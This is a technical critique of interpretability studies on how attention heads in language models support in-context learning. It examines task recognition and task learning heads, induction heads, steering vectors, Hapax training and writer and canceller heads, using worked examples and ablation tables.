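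A matched control for task recognition would split each head's contribution to the labels by the token it copied from. It would then compare two groups of heads in the same layers with equal total contributions to the labels, one whose contribution comes from the demonstration labels and one whose contribution comes from elsewhere in the prompt. Deleting either group's outputs would directly remove the same amount from the labels. If deleting the first group's outputs still lowered the TR ratio more, the extra drop would have to come from its heads' effects through later layers.

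Choosing heads without looking at the label logits avoids the circularity. Gema and colleagues tried this by replacing $\phi_j$ with the attention weight. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 heads chosen by attention reduced the overlap to 0.148, slightly less damage than their own score produced. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating 20 heads reduced the overlap to 0.118 when the heads were chosen by attention, compared with 0.369 when they were chosen by the original score. Yang and colleagues similarly found that removing heads chosen by attention to the demonstration labels lowered accuracy mainly by reducing the TR ratio. The SST-2 heads whose removal nearly eliminated valid answers on "true" and "false" questions had also been chosen for writing to two other words. These results make it unlikely that circularity explains the whole effect.

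They don't rule out general damage, because a model that can no longer produce sensible text will rarely output "positive" or "true" and so will have a low TR ratio on every dataset. Gema and colleagues checked for this by testing their ablated models on arithmetic and on facts learned in training, where performance stayed near its original level. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* uses a stricter measure, the damage to the target task minus the greatest damage to any other type of task. For task recognition heads, we could measure the ablated model's prediction error on ordinary text and examine its outputs in the 80% of cases where it no longer gives a label. Synonyms such as "good" would point to a change of wording, common words such as "the" to a loss of support for the labels, and gibberish to general damage.

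## Testing the division with altered prompts and added head outputs

Removing task recognition heads (TR heads) and removing task learning heads (TL heads) damage a model's answers differently, but this doesn't show that the two functions are independent. Suppose TL heads could only choose among labels that TR heads supply. Removing the TR heads would then destroy both functions, while removing the TL heads would destroy only the choice of label. If the two groups instead worked separately and their contributions were added together, removing the TR heads would still push most answers out of the label set, so accuracy would also collapse. Ablations on ordinary prompts can't distinguish these two possibilities.

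Yang and colleagues therefore altered the demonstrations so that they contained little information one of the functions could use, and removed each group of heads again. They also added each group's outputs to prompts without demonstrations to test what effect the outputs had on their own.

### Scrambled, numbered and flipped demonstrations

The table gives their predictions for each kind of demonstration.

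| Demonstration | Removing TR heads should | Removing TL heads should |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary, "I like it: positive" | push answers out of the label set | leave the model guessing among the labels |
| scrambled text, "tkl iieI: positive" | do as much harm as usual | do little |
| number as label, "I like it: 1" | do much less harm | do as much harm as usual |
| flipped label, "I like it: negative" | do as much harm as usual | raise accuracy |

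The predictions held for Llama-3-8B when results were averaged over the seven datasets, and the other five models gave similar results. But some of these outcomes would have been hard to avoid, so they don't all support independence equally.

Scrambling the letters in each demonstration removes any link between text and label that the model could learn. On these prompts, removing the TL heads barely affected performance, while removing the TR heads still reduced it severely. A large drop after removing the TL heads would have been evidence against the division, since it would have shown these heads doing something other than using the demonstrated pairs.

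But accuracy may have had little room to drop. If scrambled demonstrations leave a model choosing at random between two labels, it already scores about 50%, and ablating the TL heads can't lower that much. The result is more informative if the intact model still scored well above 50%. This is possible because the query stays readable and "positive" goes with praise in ordinary English, so a model can classify the film query without learning anything from the demonstrations. Choosing a label this way is still task learning in the narrower sense, and some part of the model other than the TL heads would have to do it. The TL heads would then matter only for what the model learns from the demonstrated pairs, which is closer to what Pan and colleagues mean by task learning.

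This fits Yang and colleagues' account, in which TL heads attend to the query to extract its meaning and match it to a label. With scrambled demonstrations, the heads can still process the query but have no examples to match it with. Scrambling also splits the text into many more tokens, which may change where other heads attend. Pairing the labels with readable but unrelated sentences would remove the mapping from text to labels without this side effect.

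### Why TR heads should still matter when labels are numbers

The number test replaces "negative" with "0" and "positive" with "1", and the six question types with the numbers 0 to 5. Removing the TR heads then had little effect, while removing the TL heads lowered accuracy about as much as usual. Since accuracy could still fall, a floor effect can't explain why removing the TR heads did so little.

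Yang and colleagues expected this because the new labels change the label set that the TR heads recognise. Yet they also describe TR heads as attending to the demonstration labels to find the possible answers. A head that did this for any prompt would attend to "0" and "1" and make those answers more likely, and removing it would still make the model answer outside the label set more often. The prediction makes sense only if TR heads are tied to particular labels, or at least to a particular kind of label.

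The interpretation of this result depends on which prompts Yang and colleagues used to compute the TR scores, which they don't specify. If they chose the heads on prompts with the original words, other heads must handle number labels. The TR heads might serve word labels in general, which would also explain why heads chosen with "positive" and "negative" still mattered when the labels became "favourable" and "unfavourable". If they scored the heads again on the number prompts, the heads that write most strongly to the number labels weren't needed, which would be a problem for the TR score itself. Their reasoning suggests that they kept the original heads.

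On that reading, the number test is the best evidence so far against general damage, because a model that had lost the ability to produce sensible text would fail with numbers as well as words. But that reading also narrows the claim about what TR heads do, since a model can evidently recognise a label set without them.

Three of the datasets test whether one statement follows from another, and every item in them lists the options, as in "True or false?", which becomes "0 or 1?" in the number test. A model could read the label set from the query. This can't explain why removing heads did so little harm with number labels, since the word versions list their options too. Scoring the heads separately on word and number prompts, then removing each resulting list of heads under both kinds of label, would show whether one group of heads reads any label set. If so, the two lists should overlap heavily,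 and removing either should harm performance with both kinds of label.

### Which answers count as correct when labels flip

With flipped labels, removing the TL heads raised accuracy. The interpretation of this result depends on whether the correct answer to the query also flips. For example, given 100 queries with two possible labels, the intact model might give the answer its TL heads favour 60 times, while the model without these heads might guess evenly between the labels.

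| TL heads favour | Accuracy by original labels | Accuracy by flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| the label that the flipped demonstrations imply | 40% → 50% | 60% → 50% |
| the label's usual meaning | 60% → 50% | 40% → 50% |

A rise therefore has opposite explanations depending on which labels are used for scoring. With the original labels, a rise means that the TL heads had learned the wrong mapping from the demonstrations. With the flipped labels, it means that they had followed what the model learned in training instead of the demonstrations.

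Yang and colleagues don't state whether they scored answers against the original or the flipped labels. Their argument that flipping invalidates the mapping that TL heads capture fits either choice. The original labels seem more likely, because they flip only the demonstration labels, and because Jerry Wei and colleagues, whose experiments they followed in altering prompts, left the evaluation labels unchanged. If so, the result is quite good evidence that TL heads learn from demonstrations. It also agrees with the scrambled-text test, where there was nothing to learn and the heads hardly mattered. A fall would have suggested that the heads mainly apply knowledge from training.

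In the datasets with more than two labels, the flip moves each label one place along, so "true" becomes "maybe", "maybe" becomes "false" and "false" becomes "true". A model that followed these demonstrations perfectly would score 0% by the original labels, so random guessing would raise its accuracy. If accuracy rose well above chance, the rest of the model must still have been biased towards the original labels.

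Removing the TR heads reduced accuracy to nearly zero, as it did on ordinary prompts. This result adds little information, because an answer outside the label set is wrong under either scoring method.

### TR heads from one dataset and answers on six others

The number test suggests that TR heads depend on the labels, but other results suggest that they are largely the same across tasks. Over all 21 pairs of datasets, the TR rankings overlapped and correlated much more than the TL rankings did. The TR heads chosen on SST-2 also mattered on many of the other six datasets.

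The labels don't explain those exceptions. SNLI has the same three labels and prompt template as CB, a smaller dataset of the same kind. Yet in the Llama models, removing the SST-2 heads brought CB close to zero and harmed SNLI less, so something other than the label set must affect how well the heads transfer. In Yi-34B, the SST-2 heads mattered a lot for SNLI but not for the second set of film reviews, which has the same labels and template as SST-2. If these heads tracked the label set, they should have mattered most for the film reviews.

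The effects were also weaker in both Qwen models. Yang and colleagues ran Yi-34B and the larger Qwen model in 4-bit precision, which compresses a model and can slightly alter its computation. They didn't compress Qwen2-7B, so compression can't account for the weaker effects there. Removing SST-2's TL heads on the same six datasets would also be a useful test. If those heads mattered as much elsewhere, transfer would not be specific to TR heads.

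### Capitals and opposites in one prompt

Yang and colleagues used the prompts that combine capitals and opposites to test transfer within a single prompt. The test followed up findings on composite tasks in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). Each demonstration pairs two inputs with two answers, as in "Germany, quick → Berlin, slow". Yang and colleagues scored the heads separately for each answer and removed the heads for one task while testing the other. If each task had its own TR heads, removing one set should have left the other task intact.

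The overlap between the two lists of heads, measured by the Jaccard coefficient (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one), was 0.34 for TR heads and 0.19 for TL heads. The rank correlation was also higher for TR heads (0.84) than for TL heads (0.30).

These Jaccard values fit lists of 51 or 102 heads (5% or 10% of the model's 1,024), not the usual 3%. If the lists have 102 heads, the two tasks share 52 TR heads and 32 TL heads, while two random lists of that length would share about ten. About a third of the TL heads are shared, so they are less task-specific than the contrast with TR heads suggests.

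Yang and colleagues ablated the top 10% of heads for opposites when testing capitals, but only the top 3% of heads for capitals when testing opposites. The TR and TL groups were the same size within each test, so their effects can be compared fairly there, but the difference in size between tests means the results don't show which task depends more on the other's heads. The small effect of removing TL heads is more notable when about 102 are removed than when about 31 are, especially if a third of the 102 also ranked highly for capitals.

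The results don't establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that a single set of TR heads tracks both sets of answers. A head that matters for both tasks can write something different for each, since it may attend to the capitals after the arrow and to the adjectives after the comma. One could check whether the shared TR heads raise adjectives such as "slow" at the arrow, where the model should name a capital. If they do, they track both sets at once. If they raise only capitals, they are more like general-purpose heads whose output depends on the position in the prompt.

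### Building a vector from head outputs

If a group of heads performs a function, its outputs might restore that function in a prompt that has no demonstrations. Yang and colleagues tested this in much the same way as Todd and colleagues had with function vectors:

1. Run the model on 50 prompts with eight demonstrations each, taken from the end of the dataset, and record the outputs of the chosen heads at the last token.
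2. Average each head's output over the 50 prompts.
3. Add the averages together to get one vector.
4. Give the model a query without demonstrations, add the vector to the residual stream at the last token halfway through the network, and let the later layers run.

In symbols, if $a_h^{(p)}$ is head $h$'s output on prompt $p$ and $H$ is the chosen 3% of heads, the vector is

$$v=\sum_{h\in H}\;\frac{1}{50}\sum_{p=1}^{50}a_h^{(p)}$$

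In Llama-3-8B, the vector from TR heads brought accuracy to about the level the model reaches with demonstrations. Yang and colleagues describe vectors from TL heads as less effective in the paper, but say in their conference slides that these vectors have no effect. They conclude that models mostly fail without demonstrations because they don't recognise which answers are allowed.

A three-token example makes this plausible. Suppose a model is given a favourable review without demonstrations, and its logits for "positive", "negative" and "the" are 2, 1 and 4. The right label already has a higher logit than the wrong one, but the model answers "the".

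| Vector added | "positive" | "negative" | "the" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 | 4 | the |
| average TR output, (3, 3, 0) | 5 | 4 | 4 | positive |
| TL output from a favourable query, (1, −1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 4 | the |
| average TL output, (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 | the |

The TR vector makes both labels more likely than "the", and the model's knowledge of English determines which label is more likely. With invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", the same vector should restore the TR ratio but leave accuracy near chance, because that knowledge would not favor either label. This would test more cleanly whether TR outputs supply only recognition.

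The last row shows why TL vectors were at a disadvantage. A useful TL output favours "positive" on some queries and "negative" on others. Averaged over a balanced set of queries, these preferences cancel, and any remainder pushes every query towards the same label. The average could still carry instructions that later layers use, but the direct effect that gives a head its high TL score is mostly gone. TL vectors' poor results in classification are therefore poor evidence about what TL heads do when the prompt contains demonstrations.

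Yang and colleagues also take this weakness as a sign that task learning builds on task recognition, which is hard to reconcile with the two being fully independent. The claims are compatible if different heads handle each one, but the choice between labels affects the answer only when some label outranks every non-label word.

The injection layer also matters. The TR heads in Llama-3-8B are in layer 26 on average, but the vector built from their outputs is added at layer 16, so it passes through layers that most of these outputs normally don't. Yang (2026) found in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* that task vectors added in early layers rotate towards directions that raise the scores of the relevant labels, while those added late mostly change in size. Such processing could explain part of a TR vector's success. Adding the vector after the last layer would show how much of that success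 comes from its direct effect on the labels.

### The Qwen models

In the two Qwen models, TL vectors worked as well as TR vectors. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models' better performance without demonstrations. Both scored above 20%, considerably more than the other models, so they had less to gain from help with recognition.

This explanation is not very convincing. Guessing among the allowed labels would give about 40% accuracy on these datasets, so an accuracy just over 20% leaves a lot of recognition to restore. Even if the Qwen models needed less help with recognition, that would only explain why TR vectors helped less, not why TL vectors did equally well. Qwen's TL heads may also support the labels as a group, which a high TL score doesn't rule out. Measuring the average amount each vector adds across all the labels would test this directly.

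### Writing reviews

Classification answers come from a short list, so Yang and colleagues also tried a task without one. They used 200 prompts asking for film reviews of at most 30 words, half for positive reviews and half for negative ones. They kept 150 prompts for testing and had ChatGPT-4o rate each review. On this task, TL vectors led to the highest ratings in most models. They explain that the reviews have no fixed set of labels, so success depends on applying the demonstrated mapping.

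The sample outputs from Llama-3-8B suggest a different explanation. Asked for a positive review without demonstrations, the model wrote a list of questions about the purpose of the review. With a TR vector it repeated the instruction, and with a vector from random heads it thanked the reader for a positive review. With the TL vector it wrote a plain review that called the film "very entertaining" and recommended it. In this case the TL vector mainly got the model to write a review at all, which most people would call recognising the task.

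One sample can't establish this, but the method also suggests it. The vector is identical for positive and negative requests, so it can't specify which sentiment to write, and the instruction already specifies that. Any gain has to come from information that helps with both. The repetition under the TR vector also makes some sense, because Yang and colleagues chose these heads for writing to "positive" and "negative". The repeated instruction contains "positive" twice, while a good review needs neither word.

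A second test used human-written book reviews with many more sentiment labels, such as "captivating" and "anticlimactic". TL vectors again beat TR and random vectors across the models, so the advantage doesn't depend on having only two labels or on reviews written by ChatGPT.

On film reviews, the exceptions were again Yi-34B and the two Qwen models. Adding vectors to Yi-34B lowered the average rating of its reviews. In both Qwen models, TL vectors raised the ratings above those of reviews written with demonstrations, which is less surprising because these models already did better without demonstrations than with them. Yang and colleagues found that the demonstrations sometimes led Qwen to write good reviews with the wrong sentiment, and suggest that TL heads filter out such misleading signals. Alternatively, averaging the head outputs may have kept the helpful part of the demonstrations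 and lost details of individual reviews.

### Moving towards the task subspace and turning within it

Yang and colleagues explain all these effects by the geometry described earlier, in which TR outputs pull the residual stream towards the task subspace and TL outputs turn it within that subspace. To test this, they took the vector at the last token three quarters of the way through the network, added the summed outputs of either group from the same prompt, and compared two measures before and after. One is the margin between the correct label and the incorrect ones. The other is the cosine of the angle between the vector $h$ and the task subspace:

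$$\text{alignment}(h)=\frac{\lVert\Pi h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $\Pi$ projects onto the subspace, as before. Adding TR outputs significantly raised the alignment. Adding TL outputs raised the margin but not the alignment.

In the earlier three-dimensional example, the correct label's vector is (1, 0, 0) and the other label's is (0, 1, 0). Suppose the stream starts at (1, 1, 10), which is far from the plane of the labels and equally distant from both labels.

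| Output added | New vector | Alignment | Angle to the correct label within the plane | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1, 10) | 0.14 | 45° | 0 |
| TR-type, (2, 1.8, 0.2) | (3, 2.8, 10.2) | 0.37 | 43° | 0.2 |
| TL-type, (0.5, −0.4, 1) | (1.5, 0.6, 11) | 0.15 | 22° | 0.9 |

Adding the TR-type output more than doubles the alignment and barely changes the angle, while adding the TL-type output halves the angle and barely changes the alignment.

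Much of this follows from how Yang and colleagues chose the heads. They also measured the heads' outputs, including the cosine between an output's projection onto the task subspace and the direction that favours the correct label. The TL score is this cosine multiplied by the length $\lVert\delta\rVert$. With two labels, that length is the same whichever label is correct, so ranking heads by TL score is the same as ranking them by the cosine. The outputs of the highest-scoring heads were therefore bound to point towards the correct label within the subspace. The prompts also overlap, since the measurements use the first 30 prompts of each dataset and the scores use the first 50.

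The TR result is less circular because the TR ranking doesn't correct for the length of a head's output. A head can rank high without being well aligned, so it is a real discovery that TR heads are much better aligned than random heads. For two labels in Llama-3-8B, a random output has an alignment of about 0.02.

Adding the outputs to the stream provides weaker evidence than it seems to. As Yang and colleagues describe it, no later layer processes the sum before they measure it, so the result is mostly vector arithmetic. In Llama-3-8B they measured at layer 24, but the TL heads are in layer 17 on average, so the stream probably already contained most of the TL outputs when the experiment added them again.

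They also compared the heads with whole layers, using the three heads with the highest TR scores and the three with the highest TL scores in each layer. Across layers, the alignment of the TR outputs correlated strongly with the alignment of everything the layer added, and the margins from the TL outputs correlated strongly with the layer's total margin. Some correlation is automatic because the heads' outputs are part of what the layer adds. Repeating the comparison with three random heads per layer would show how much. The experiment that removed these heads from every layer is stronger evidence because the rest of the model had to recompute without them. Choosing the heads on one half of the prompts and repeating that experiment on the other half would avoid selecting and testing heads on the same prompts. Recording the model's answers would test whether the geometry matters for its predictions.

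## What induction heads and function vector heads contribute

Induction heads are identified by their attention pattern, and function vector heads by the effect of their average output in a new prompt. Neither test distinguishes task recognition from task learning, so a head of either type could help the model find the possible answers, choose among them, or both.

### Induction heads in the TR and TL rankings

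Yang and colleagues ranked every head in Llama-3-8B by induction score, TR score and TL score. Among the top 3% of each ranking, induction heads overlapped much more with TR heads than with TL heads. The top 10% of induction heads had an average position of about the top 20% in the TR ranking, where identical rankings would give the top 5%. Their average position in the TL ranking was only the top 50%, which is what unrelated rankings would give.

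Removing the top 3% of induction heads had much the same effect as removing TR heads. Accuracy fell sharply, mainly because the model gave answers outside the label set, and the other five models showed the same pattern. Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads affect in-context learning mainly through recognition. Some earlier studies found that induction heads promote the correct label, and others found that they mislead the model. A head that copies every label in the prompt does both, so this conclusion could reconcile the earlier findings, as Yang and colleagues point out.

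### What the induction score measures

This conclusion depends on how Yang and colleagues scored induction heads. For each head, they added up the attention from the last token of the prompt to all eight demonstration labels, whether or not those labels were right for the query, rather than using repeated random tokens.

At the final colon of a TREC prompt, a strict induction head would attend to the first word of each earlier question as well as to the labels, because the prompts have a colon after both "Question" and "Type". This score counts only the attention to the labels. A head could also score highly because it attends to label words for some reason unrelated to the colons before them.

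The score also favours overlap with TR heads over overlap with TL heads. Suppose two label vectors are orthogonal unit vectors, and the first three heads below copy each label in proportion to their attention to it. The fourth reads only the query.

| Head | Adds to correct, incorrect label | Induction score | TR score | TL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attends equally to both labels | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0 |
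| prefers the correct label | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| attends only to the correct label | 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| reads the query | 0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.41 |

The induction score can't distinguish the first three heads, although the first contributes nothing to task learning and the third always favours the correct label. The third head also has a lower TL score than the fourth, even though its margin is four times as large. A head that only copies labels never lowers the incorrect one, so its TL score in this example can't exceed 1. The weak link between induction heads and TL heads is therefore partly due to how the scores are defined.

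Another reason for doubt is that the link between induction heads and recognition depends on which method finds the recognition heads. When Yang and colleagues used direct logit attribution, the heads that added most to the summed label logits were largely the same as the TR heads, yet their link to induction heads was weak. Yang and colleagues count this against direct logit attribution, because it can't explain why induction heads matter.

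The difference may arise because the TR score ignores the sign of a head's output. If many induction heads lower the labels' logits, or raise one and lower another, their attention to the labels doesn't mean that they support the labels as a group. Measuring the average amount that induction heads add to the labels' logits, relative to the rest of the vocabulary, would test whether they support the labels as a group.

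The ablation also doesn't show whether induction heads help the model choose between labels, because most answers fell outside the label set. Crosbie and Shutova scored only the allowed labels. In the same model, they found that removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores hurt performance on the four-label word task far more than removing random heads. Those heads therefore helped the model choose among the labels, at least when the labels were arbitrary. This is good evidence that induction heads support task learning as well as task recognition.

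### Depth and attention

The table gives the average layer of the top 3% of heads of each type, over all seven datasets.

| Model (number of layers) | TL heads | Induction heads | TR heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (32) | 16.9 | 16.7 | 26.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 16.9 | 16.7 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28) | 14.5 | 15.7 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2-7B (28) | 19.1 | 18.6 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 56.8 |
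| Yi-34B (60) | 36.6 | 38.2 | 47.2 |

TR heads are 6 to 13 layers deeper than induction heads in every model, which is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' description of induction heads as a subset of TR heads. The two lists are the same length, so if one were a subset of the other, they would be identical and have the same average layer. On SST-2, the heads that appeared on both lists were mostly in the deeper layers, so it would be more accurate to say that the deeper induction heads tend to be TR heads.

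We can infer little about the functions of induction heads and TL heads from their similar average depths. In Llama-3-8B, both averages are close to the middle of the network, where the average of randomly chosen heads would also fall. The similarity also depends on the threshold used to select heads. With the top 10% of heads in Qwen2.5-32B, TL heads average layer 39.4 and induction heads average layer 45.1.

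The attention profiles separate the groups more clearly, since TR heads attend more to the demonstration labels and TL heads mostly to the query. But attention to the query isn't enough to determine which label matches its meaning. A head could rely on word meanings when the labels are "positive" and "negative", but when they are "0" and "1", the pairing between meanings and labels has to come from the demonstrations. Removing TL heads still lowered accuracy with those labels, so either earlier heads bring the pairing to the tokens that TL heads read, or later layers combine it with what TL heads write.

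Gao and Gao's reader heads select the answer differently, by attending to the labels of sentences that match the query. Yang and colleagues' induction score would rank such heads highly, although their attention selects the answer. When the labels are invented, heads that attend to them may therefore account for much of the task learning.

### Why learning appears before recognition

Yang and colleagues find that a model learns a task before it recognises it. They explain this seemingly odd order by their definitions, which concern two separate gaps in the logits. Task learning is the gap between the correct label and the incorrect ones, and task recognition is the gap between the labels and all other words. The first gap can open before the second, and in their measurements it opens much earlier.

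The order depends on these definitions. If recognition means working out which task the demonstrations illustrate, it could happen early without raising any label's logit. The model could store that information in directions unrelated to the label vectors, and later layers could use it to raise the labels' logits. The measurements show when the labels overtake other words, but not when the model identifies the task.

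The two gaps also start at different values. If every token's logit were an independent random number with a standard deviation of 1, the average gap between the correct and incorrect labels would be zero, and any consistent preference for the correct label would make it positive. But the highest of 128,000 random logits would be about 4.4, while the higher of the two labels' logits would average only 0.6, so the gap between the labels and the rest would start at about −3.8. Even if both gaps grew at the same rate, the second would become positive much later. Comparing how fast they grow in each layer would be fairer than comparing when they cross zero.

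The correct label's early lead may also come from pretraining. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, an earlier paper by the same group (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025), offers some evidence for this. They replaced the labels "true", "maybe" and "false" in SNLI with "@", "#" and "!", and ran the prompts through Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers. At each layer, they found the directions along which the final token's vectors varied most, and looked up the tokens closest to those directions. "False" appeared at layer 24, but the symbols appeared only at layer 45. On SST-2, "positive" appeared at layer 25 and the first symbol at layer 41.

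So the model represented the usual labels well before the labels that fit the demonstrations. This evidence is only suggestive, because these lists contain just ten tokens per layer and many are unrelated to the task. Still, it fits the view that an early preference for the correct natural label reflects the model's prior knowledge. That preference counts as task learning in the narrower sense, but not as learning from the demonstrations.

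### Previous-token heads and induction heads

A previous-token head, the kind of earlier head that induction heads rely on, attends from each token to the one before it. In the geometry paper, Yang and colleagues asked how each type changes the vector at the final token, and measured two properties after every layer:

- **Separability** is how well a simple linear classifier can tell the classes apart. They trained it on half of the queries and tested it on the rest.
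- **Alignment** is how well the differences between classes match the directions that the model uses to produce the labels.

The paper proves that, with two labels, accuracy can't exceed that of the best linear boundary between the classes. A model reaches that limit if one of the labels always outranks every non-label word and if the direction that best separates the classes matches the difference between the two label vectors. The first condition corresponds to recognition and the second to learning, both in the narrower sense. The paper uses "alignment" to cover both.

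They then set the outputs of the top 10% of each type of head to zero. In Llama 2 70B, which has 5,120 heads, this removes about 500 at a time.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Main change in the final token's vector |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80.6% | |
| random | 79.1% | negligible |
| previous-token heads | 33.1% | classes become less separable |
| induction heads | 2.5% | alignment collapses, separability largely survives |

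Guessing among the labels of the six datasets would give an accuracy of about 39%. An accuracy of 2.5% is so far below this that most of the model's answers must have been outside the label set, unless it was systematically choosing wrong labels. This agrees with the later finding that removing induction heads damages recognition.

Alignment also fell on measures that compare the labels only with each other. One of them is

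$$\frac{\hat\delta\cdot(\mu_A-\mu_B)}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average vectors for queries of the two classes, $\hat\delta$ is the direction of the difference between the label vectors, and $\sigma$ is the spread within the classes along that direction. A head that supported both labels equally on every query would add the same vector to both averages, and removing it wouldn't directly change their difference. The drop suggests that induction heads also help the model prefer different labels for different queries. This is task learning in the narrower sense, so the earlier paper's own measurements weaken the later claim that induction heads serve mainly recognition.

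Previous-token heads seem to have a more general role. Without demonstrations, removing them still reduced separability and alignment, while removing induction heads had practically no effect. The classes were also almost as separable without demonstrations as with them, even though eight demonstrations raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 0.3% to 76.2%. Yang and colleagues infer that previous-token heads help encode the query's meaning. That makes the heads necessary for choosing a label well, but not specific to in-context learning.

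When the prompt contains demonstrations, removing a previous-token head also deprives induction heads of the information they use to find the labels, so whole-head ablation combines this loss with the damage to the query. The random heads were not matched by layer, and previous-token heads are concentrated in early layers, where removing any head may do more harm.

### When the prompt lacks the right label

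The relative importance of induction heads and previous-token heads reverses when the correct label is missing from the demonstrations. Yang and colleagues built a dataset of 180 famous people across six professions. A prompt might ask for Taylor Swift's profession after four demonstrations, none labeled "singer". On such prompts, removing previous-token heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads. The intact model was considerably more accurate when at least one demonstration had the correct label.

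This makes sense if induction heads mainly copy. They can copy "singer" when it appears in the prompt, but otherwise they can only copy professions that are wrong for this query. Copying "actor" may still push the model toward naming a profession, since related words share some directions, and the induction heads did affect alignment in this test. The test set had only 90 names, and the intact model started from a lower accuracy, so the sizes of the drops matter less than the change in their order.

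*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes a similar reversal in models trained to copy less. The method, Hapax, omits the training loss on any token that completes a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same text. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat", for example, the second "cat" and the second "sat" wouldn't count. The experimenters trained one 1-billion-parameter model this way and another normally, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. Hapax excluded 31.7% of those tokens from the loss.

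Copying largely disappeared in the Hapax model. After 5,000 steps, it correctly continued 13.3% of repeated random sequences, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A third model that ignored the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so the reduced training signal can't explain the difference. During training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at least once, compared with one in the Hapax model.

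The experimenters tested both models on 34 tasks, such as naming a capital, in which the model has to produce an answer rather than extract it from the query. Each prompt had five demonstrations. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the demonstrations by chance. To prevent this, a second version of the test excluded demonstrations with the right answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

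| Tasks | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| 11 knowledge tasks | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| 8 translation tasks | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 3 sentence-level tasks | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |

The overall averages show that a model can learn such tasks with few strong induction heads. On the sentence-level tasks, which are closer to the classification prompts of Yang and colleagues, the ordinary model scored four times as high as the Hapax model when the answer could appear in the prompt. Excluding the answer cut the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.2% to 4.7%. Copying thus seems very useful when the prompt contains the possible answers, and harmful when it contains only wrong ones.

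The Hapax model may have done better in the second test by avoiding repetition, which helps when the answer is never in the prompt, rather than by being better at producing new answers. Its training ignored tokens where copying would have been right but still penalised copying where it was wrong. Its accuracy on repeated natural text fell during training, which suggests that it learned to avoid repetition. All the averages are also low, and the main comparison uses one training run per method, although a larger pair of models showed similar trends.

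Hapax also can't show what induction heads do in an ordinary model, because a model that can't rely on copying may develop other mechanisms. It does weaken the idea that function vector heads develop from induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt had found correlational evidence that heads with high prefix-matching scores later turn into other heads important for in-context learning. But function vector heads still developed in the Hapax model and still mattered for these tasks, so they can develop without many strong induction heads preceding them.

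### Writers and cancellers

Function vector heads are harder to place in the TR and TL groups. The function vector score uses a head's average output, which retains little of any preference that varies with the query. The score should therefore be higher for heads that carry information about the task as a whole, which is closer to recognition as Pan and colleagues define it. But function vector heads are not simply TR heads. As Yang and colleagues note, Yin and Steinhardt found function vector heads only slightly deeper than induction heads, whereas TR heads are much deeper.

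Wang's cancellers are heads of this kind that work against the correct answer. Wang's prompts contained four pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule, followed by an unlabelled fifth pair. For example, if A means a sum above 7, then "3,5" is A, "1,2" is B, and the answer for "6,3" is A. Wang calls one family of tasks hierarchical. Its rules depend on how the numbers or their sum compare with a threshold, or on whether the numbers are equal. The rules in the other family, called modular, depend on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

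Wang first used 192 prompts to find heads whose direct contribution depended on the demonstration labels. Then, for 200 pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules, Wang intervened on each head's direct route to the answer and calculated

$$d_h=\text{average of }\frac{R_h-R_{\text{altered}}}{R_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{altered}}}$$

Here $R$ is the log probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, measured under the original rule, the altered rule and the intervention on head $h$. The average covers only pairs in which changing the rule moved $R$ by more than 0.5 nats. Heads that passed a significance test count as writers if $d_h$ was at least 0.05, and as cancellers if it was −0.05 or lower. There were 54 writers and 27 cancellers across two task families and three Pythia models, counting a head twice if it qualified in both families.

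Writer heads placed 34–52% of their attention on the demonstration labels, and canceller heads placed 9 to 17 percentage points less. In Wang's token-by-token split, the contributions of most canceller heads still came mainly from the demonstrations and the query.

Wang then kept the attention weights of the strongest canceller in each setting and shuffled the value vectors among the tokens. This removed 52–83% of the head's negative contribution. In the smallest model's hierarchical task, for example, one head's contribution went from −0.216 to −0.040 nats. The suppression therefore depends on which values receive the most attention. The shuffle mixes labels, numbers and punctuation, so it can't show which of these matters, but the token-by-token split for that head showed that nearly all of its negative contribution came from the demonstration labels.

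$R$ compares two labels only with each other, so these roles concern task learning in the narrower sense. A head that adds 2 to the correct label and 3 to the other is a canceller, but it still helps the model answer with a label.

It's also unclear how many of these heads are function vector heads in the usual sense. A head that opposes the correct answer would normally rank low on Todd and colleagues' score. Wang calls the heads candidates and says that the overlap between the two selections is unknown.

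### How opposed heads can make a group look unimportant

After fixing the heads' roles, Wang removed the writers alone, the cancellers alone, and both groups together on 500 new prompts per setting. The table shows the average change in $R$, in nats. The first three columns of results replace the removed heads' outputs with zeros, and the last uses each head's average output on the task.

| Task and model | Writers | Cancellers | Both | Both, with averages |
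|---|---|---|---|---|
| hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | −0.34 |
| hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | −0.24 |
| modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | −0.23 |
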